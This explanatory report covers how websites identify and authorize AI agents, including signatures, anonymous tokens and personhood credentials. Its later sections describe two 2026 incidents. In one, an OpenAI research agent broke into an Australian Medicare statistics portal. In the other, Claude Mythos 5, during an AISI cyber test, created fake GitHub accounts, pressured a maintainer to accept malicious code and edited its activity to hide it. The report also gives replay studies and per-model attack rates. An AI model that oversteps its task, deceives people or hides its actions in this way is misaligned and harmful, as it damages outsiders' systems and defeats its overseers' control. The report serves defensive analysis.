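In this basic form, the signature doesn't cover the page or the contents of the request. Somebody who copied it could use it elsewhere in the same shop until 14:01. The operator can prevent this by adding a random number that the shop accepts only once, and can also sign more of the request. Key-bound access tokens use similar proofs, but those proofs are tied to a permission, which a Web Bot Auth signature doesn't contain.

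The underlying signature format, HTTP Message Signatures, has been an IETF standard since 2024. The IETF set up a working group for Web Bot Auth in 2025, but the rules for agents and their key files were still drafts at the end of that year. Cloudflare, which helped write the drafts, was already checking the signatures, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was signing its requests. Visa built its Trusted Agent Protocol on the same method. Amazon's cloud division had added Web Bot Auth to a browser tool that customers' agents can use on other companies' sites.

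The method suits an agent that runs on its operator's servers better than Comet, which runs on the customer's computer. If every copy of Comet contained Perplexity's private key, any user could extract it and sign requests from other software. Perplexity could instead sign each request on its servers and send the signature to the browser, or give each copy its own key. The first option adds a delay and lets Perplexity observe more of what its users do, while the second could create a lasting identifier for each user. Signing is easiest for agents that contact shops from their operator's servers, but after the August ruling those agents may also carry more legal risk under the CFAA.

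### What a shop learns from a signature

Suppose three requests reach the shop from assistant.example. In the first, Ana has asked for printer ink. In the second, a thief with Ana's stolen password has told the same assistant to buy gift cards. In the third, the assistant is working for Ana but has read a malicious product review and is about to send her order history to a stranger. The operator's software signs all three requests with valid signatures. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) argues that the new identity layer for agents identifies the agent making a request but doesn't show whether the site should allow it.

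The signature still helps the shop. An impostor can't pass as the assistant without the key, and the shop knows which company to contact when something goes wrong. The shop can also set limits for each operator and block one with a bad record. To distinguish Ana from the thief, it needs evidence from Ana, such as a fresh login or a mandate she has signed. The third request is harder because both the agent and its permission are genuine.

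Identifying agents reliably also makes it easier for a site to shut out competitors. According to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*, Amazon added agents and crawlers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to its robots.txt file in August 2025. A site uses this file to list the programs it doesn't want, but programs can ignore it. At the time, Amazon was testing Buy For Me, its own feature for buying from other companies' websites. If every agent signed its requests, Amazon could enforce its list exactly, admitting partners' agents and refusing rivals' agents even if they were just as secure.

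An agent that signs its requests may therefore do worse than one that passes for Chrome. Sites could change this by treating unrecognised automation more strictly than signed agents, but they would then mistake some people with unusual browsers for bots. Sites might also refuse small developers' agents that have valid signatures from unknown domains. A few companies that filter traffic for many sites could end up deciding which operators are acceptable.

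### Linking a person's activities

A signature identifies software, but it could also become one of the shared identifiers that Flanagan worries about. The risk depends on whether customers share a key. If an operator uses one key for a million customers, a shop learns only that the visitor is acting for one of them. If each customer's agent has its own key, the key identifier distinguishes that customer from the others.

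Suppose Ana's assistant uses such a key for a year. It orders medicine from a pharmacy, asks a letting agency about cheaper flats and applies for a job. Each company sees the same identifier. If they share their records, or sell them to the same data broker, the broker can infer that one person is ill, short of money and planning to leave her employer, even if none of the three disclosed her name. One later purchase with a delivery address would link her name to all these records. Browser makers have spent years restricting cookies that follow people between sites. A permanent agent key would allow the same kind of tracking, and Ana could not simply delete it as she can a cookie.

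The instructions an agent passes on would add to this profile. Flanagan points out that they may reveal not only Ana's aims and limits but also which decisions she is willing to hand over.

The main argument for lasting identifiers is accountability, which Flanagan considers perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent at all. If an agent exceeds its budget or discloses a secret, someone has to find out who gave it what authority. A shop could support this without knowing the user, by recording the operator's signature and a random number for the visit. The operator could keep a private record linking the number to Ana, and an investigator could ask the operator to look it up after a complaint. This would prevent shops from combining their records through the agent's key, but Ana would have to trust the operator, which could see everything her assistant did.

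### Proving permission without a name

Some existing methods let a person prove less about themselves. The simplest, which OpenID Connect has long supported, is for an identity provider to give each service a different identifier for the same user. The pharmacy could recognise Ana's agent when it returned, but could not match its records with the letting agency's by comparing identifiers. The identity provider could still match them.

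Privacy Pass, which the IETF standardised in 2024, can also keep the issuer from making that connection. Apple has used the technique since 2022 to spare people some of the puzzles that websites use to detect bots. One version relies on blind signatures. Suppose an issuer has checked that Ana is a real customer and will vouch for a limited number of visits by her agent. The issuer has a public key (*N*, *e*) and a private number *d*. Leaving out the hashing and padding that a real system needs, it works as follows:

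1. The agent picks a random token *m* and a random number *r*. It sends the issuer *m* · *r*ᵉ mod *N*, which hides *m*.
2. The issuer raises this to the power *d* and returns the result. Because *r*ᵉᵈ = *r* mod *N*, the result equals *m*ᵈ · *r*.
3. The agent divides by *r* and is left with *m*ᵈ, a valid signature on a token the issuer has never seen.
4. The agent gives the shop *m* and *m*ᵈ. The shop checks that (*m*ᵈ)ᵉ = *m* mod *N* and that nobody has used *m* before.

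The shop learns that the issuer vouched for somebody, but the token doesn't reveal that it was Ana, even if the shop and the issuer compare records. In 2025 Cloudflare proposed using related anonymous credentials for agents, so that a site could limit how many requests each user's agent makes without tracking the user across visits. Other credential schemes let a person prove a single fact, such as being over 18, without revealing the rest of the credential.

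These methods work best on public pages, where a site needs to control traffic or check one fact. They help less with the access that Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over, because Amazon has to know whose order history to open and needs Ana's address to send her the ink. Anonymous tokens also don't hide her network address. An issuer that cannot recognise a token cannot easily cancel it if Ana's agent misbehaves, so it has to rely on short expiry times. A site can also refuse every issuer except its own partners, so the tokens can improve Ana's privacy without giving her more choice of agent.

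## Two agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

Unlike Comet's Assistant, which shopped for customers who had asked it to, two other agents went far beyond their tasks in June and July 2026 and interfered with strangers' systems. Neither needed a stolen token like those taken from Drift. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The other agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

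### The Medicare portal breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

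The agent did not use anyone's credentials. OpenAI later told the agency that the model had made the server run instructions sent through its public interface, "without a private account or password". The agent read some of the portal's program files and settings, listed its files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that it did reach aggregate health statistics. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct effects as minor, but the government has not published its review's findings, so outsiders cannot check this.

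OpenAI traced the breach to its own agent by reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it the next afternoon. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard of the incident nine days after the email. Slow handling in Canberra therefore accounts for about nine of the 92 days between the breach and the prime minister's office hearing of it.

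### What identity controls would have changed at the portal

An access token protects data only if the service requires one before returning the data. The portal's public interface did not require a token, so limits attached to the agent's identity would have had no effect there.

OpenAI could have signed the agent's requests with Web Bot Auth, as it does for its ChatGPT agent. The signatures would not have prevented the break-in, but they could have left OpenAI's name in the portal's logs if Services Australia had recorded them. OpenAI would have had to add them at a gateway that carried all the agent's traffic, because an agent that can run its own commands can also send unsigned requests. Services Australia's staff would also have needed a reason to check the logs, and they seem not to have noticed the intrusion, since they had to establish in September that the vulnerability was real.

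Limiting the agent to a list of approved websites might not have helped much, because the portal was a sensible source for research on medical spending and would probably have been on the list. OpenAI would have needed a gateway that inspected each request and blocked attempts to run commands on the server. Services Australia could also have limited what the portal's software could reach on the server, which would have restricted human intruders too. Attestation would not have raised an alarm if OpenAI's machine was running the intended software.

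A person asked to approve "read Medicare statistics" would probably have agreed. It would have been better to ask after the health institute's systems had blocked the agent, when somebody could have told it to stop looking for non-public data. Investigators later used OpenAI's records to find the breach, so automatic monitoring of those records might have caught it in June.

### Mythos 5 in the AI Security Institute's test

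AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It did not tell the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks this mistake contributed to the agents' behaviour but does not fully explain it, because some agents with correct instructions behaved similarly.

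In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means and turned to an open-source project on GitHub. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that the project's developers had nothing to do with the test. The agent got past GitHub's checks on new accounts, submitted malicious code and used several fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world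 harm.

AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI then told GitHub and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the affected users. AISI published its report on 4 August.

### Replays of the attack

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. They took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added information showing that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools and no internet access.

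After an average of about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when the researchers asked whether an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with 16 additions, it continued the attack in every trial. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. The explicit prohibition helped a great deal, but not reliably enough to be the only safeguard.

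Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, but human developers who use such assistants keep these files too. Every clearly invalid argument the team found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

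The team also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
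| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The later Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that the scenario was an alignment test, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs its reasoning included the claim that the tool results were fabricated.

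The practical barriers included checks on new accounts. In one simulated run, Mythos 5 could not create a GitHub account because of a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. GPT-5.5's score of zero may therefore be due more to such obstacles than to its restraint.

### What would have stopped Mythos 5

Narrower network permissions would have been the most useful control. The agents needed to download tools, but not to open accounts or post messages. A gateway could have allowed the downloads and blocked the rest, even while the model believed that everyone it met was simulated. AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to these simulated networks. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

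Approval by AISI's staff could also have worked if they had seen the agent's exact message and its destination. If they had relied on the agent's summary instead, it might have described the maintainer as simulated. Asking the model directly would have had the same weakness. In the replays it often answered correctly, but only after the researchers had given it more evidence than it had during the incident.

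The maintainer was also an approver, and the fake accounts were an attempt to corrupt that approval by making one agent's request look like the opinion of several developers. The attempt failed because the maintainer did not give in to the apparent support.

An agent identifier would have helped GitHub connect the accounts only if the agent had presented it each time. Attestation would not have helped, because AISI was running the model it intended to test.

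### Agents that can open new accounts

Disabling the expense agent in Entra works because the claims database accepts only tokens that Entra has issued. But GitHub lets strangers create accounts so that they can contribute to public projects, and an agent can ignore the identity its employer gave it and sign up as somebody else. The permissions, sponsor and off switch attached to the original identity have no effect on the new account. GitHub can close that account, but the agent may be able to open another. After the public challenge in AISI's test, Mythos 5 considered continuing under a new identity.

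Agents can also share accounts. One of AISI's agents left public instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. GitHub's logs could show what each account had done, but investigators could infer little about the number of agents from the number of accounts.

Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. In a 2002 paper, John Douceur showed that a large network cannot realistically rule out such attacks without a trusted authority to vouch for its members. Websites usually make accounts more expensive instead, for instance by requiring a phone number. If each account costs $10, a spammer who needs 10,000 accounts must pay $100,000, but an agent creating five apparent supporters pays only $50. A project can give less weight to opinions from new accounts, but this also makes it harder for genuine newcomers to be heard.

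### Proof of personhood

Another response is to require evidence that each account belongs to a different person. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues described a way to do this without revealing the person's name in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). If Ana wanted to join a code-hosting site that used such a scheme, it could work like this:

1. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that Ana is a real person and that it has not already given her a credential.
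2. Her phone creates a secret number, and the issuer certifies it without seeing it.
3. When she joins the site, her phone computes a pseudonym from the secret and the site's name. It sends the pseudonym with a mathematical proof that it comes from a certified secret, but keeps the secret itself.
4. If she tries to open a second account there, her phone produces the same pseudonym and the site refuses. Other sites receive different pseudonyms.

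If GitHub had required this for every account, Mythos 5 would have needed a person's credential before it could submit any code. The scheme would have made no difference to the Medicare breach, because the agent did not open an account.

The first step is the most expensive and intrusive. An issuer that relies on official documents excludes people who have none, while one that relies on biometrics has to persuade people to have their bodies scanned. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises to give each person one credential. Authorities in Kenya, Spain and Hong Kong ordered it to stop collecting such data, at least temporarily, in 2023 and 2024. A single issuer could also shut someone out of every site that requires its credential. Having several issuers reduces that power but lets one person collect several credentials.

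A credential proves that a person enrolled, but it doesn't prove that a person is using the account now. Ana could sell hers or give it to an agent. She might also lose her phone, and an overly lenient recovery process would let people claim second credentials. If a site bans her by mistake, she can't start again under a new pseudonym.

Strict rules would also exclude honest agents. A site could instead let each person register a few accounts labelled as agents and hold that person responsible for them. This seems reasonable for voting or for approving code that many others will run. Requiring registration to read public pages would burden everyone and protect very little.

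### Attribution and notification

In both incidents, the organisation running the agent discovered what the agent had done, but searches for such incidents can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. The search missed a group of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected.

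Australia plans to press companies to report such incidents. On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from its review. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). A new regulator could penalise companies that do not notify the government quickly, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports.

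The effect of a reporting deadline depends on when the reporting period starts. European data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a personal data breach to a regulator after becoming aware of it. If OpenAI became aware of the portal breach by 12 August, a similar rule for agents would have required it to report the breach by 15 August. The rule would not have affected the eight weeks before 12 August.

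The review also proposes a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. Prosecutors might then not have to prove that anyone intended a break-in, which would be hard to show when an agent chose the target itself. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. If Australia creates the offence, courts will have to decide which precautions are reasonable. Network limits and live monitoring are likely candidates, since AISI committed itself to both after its own incident.
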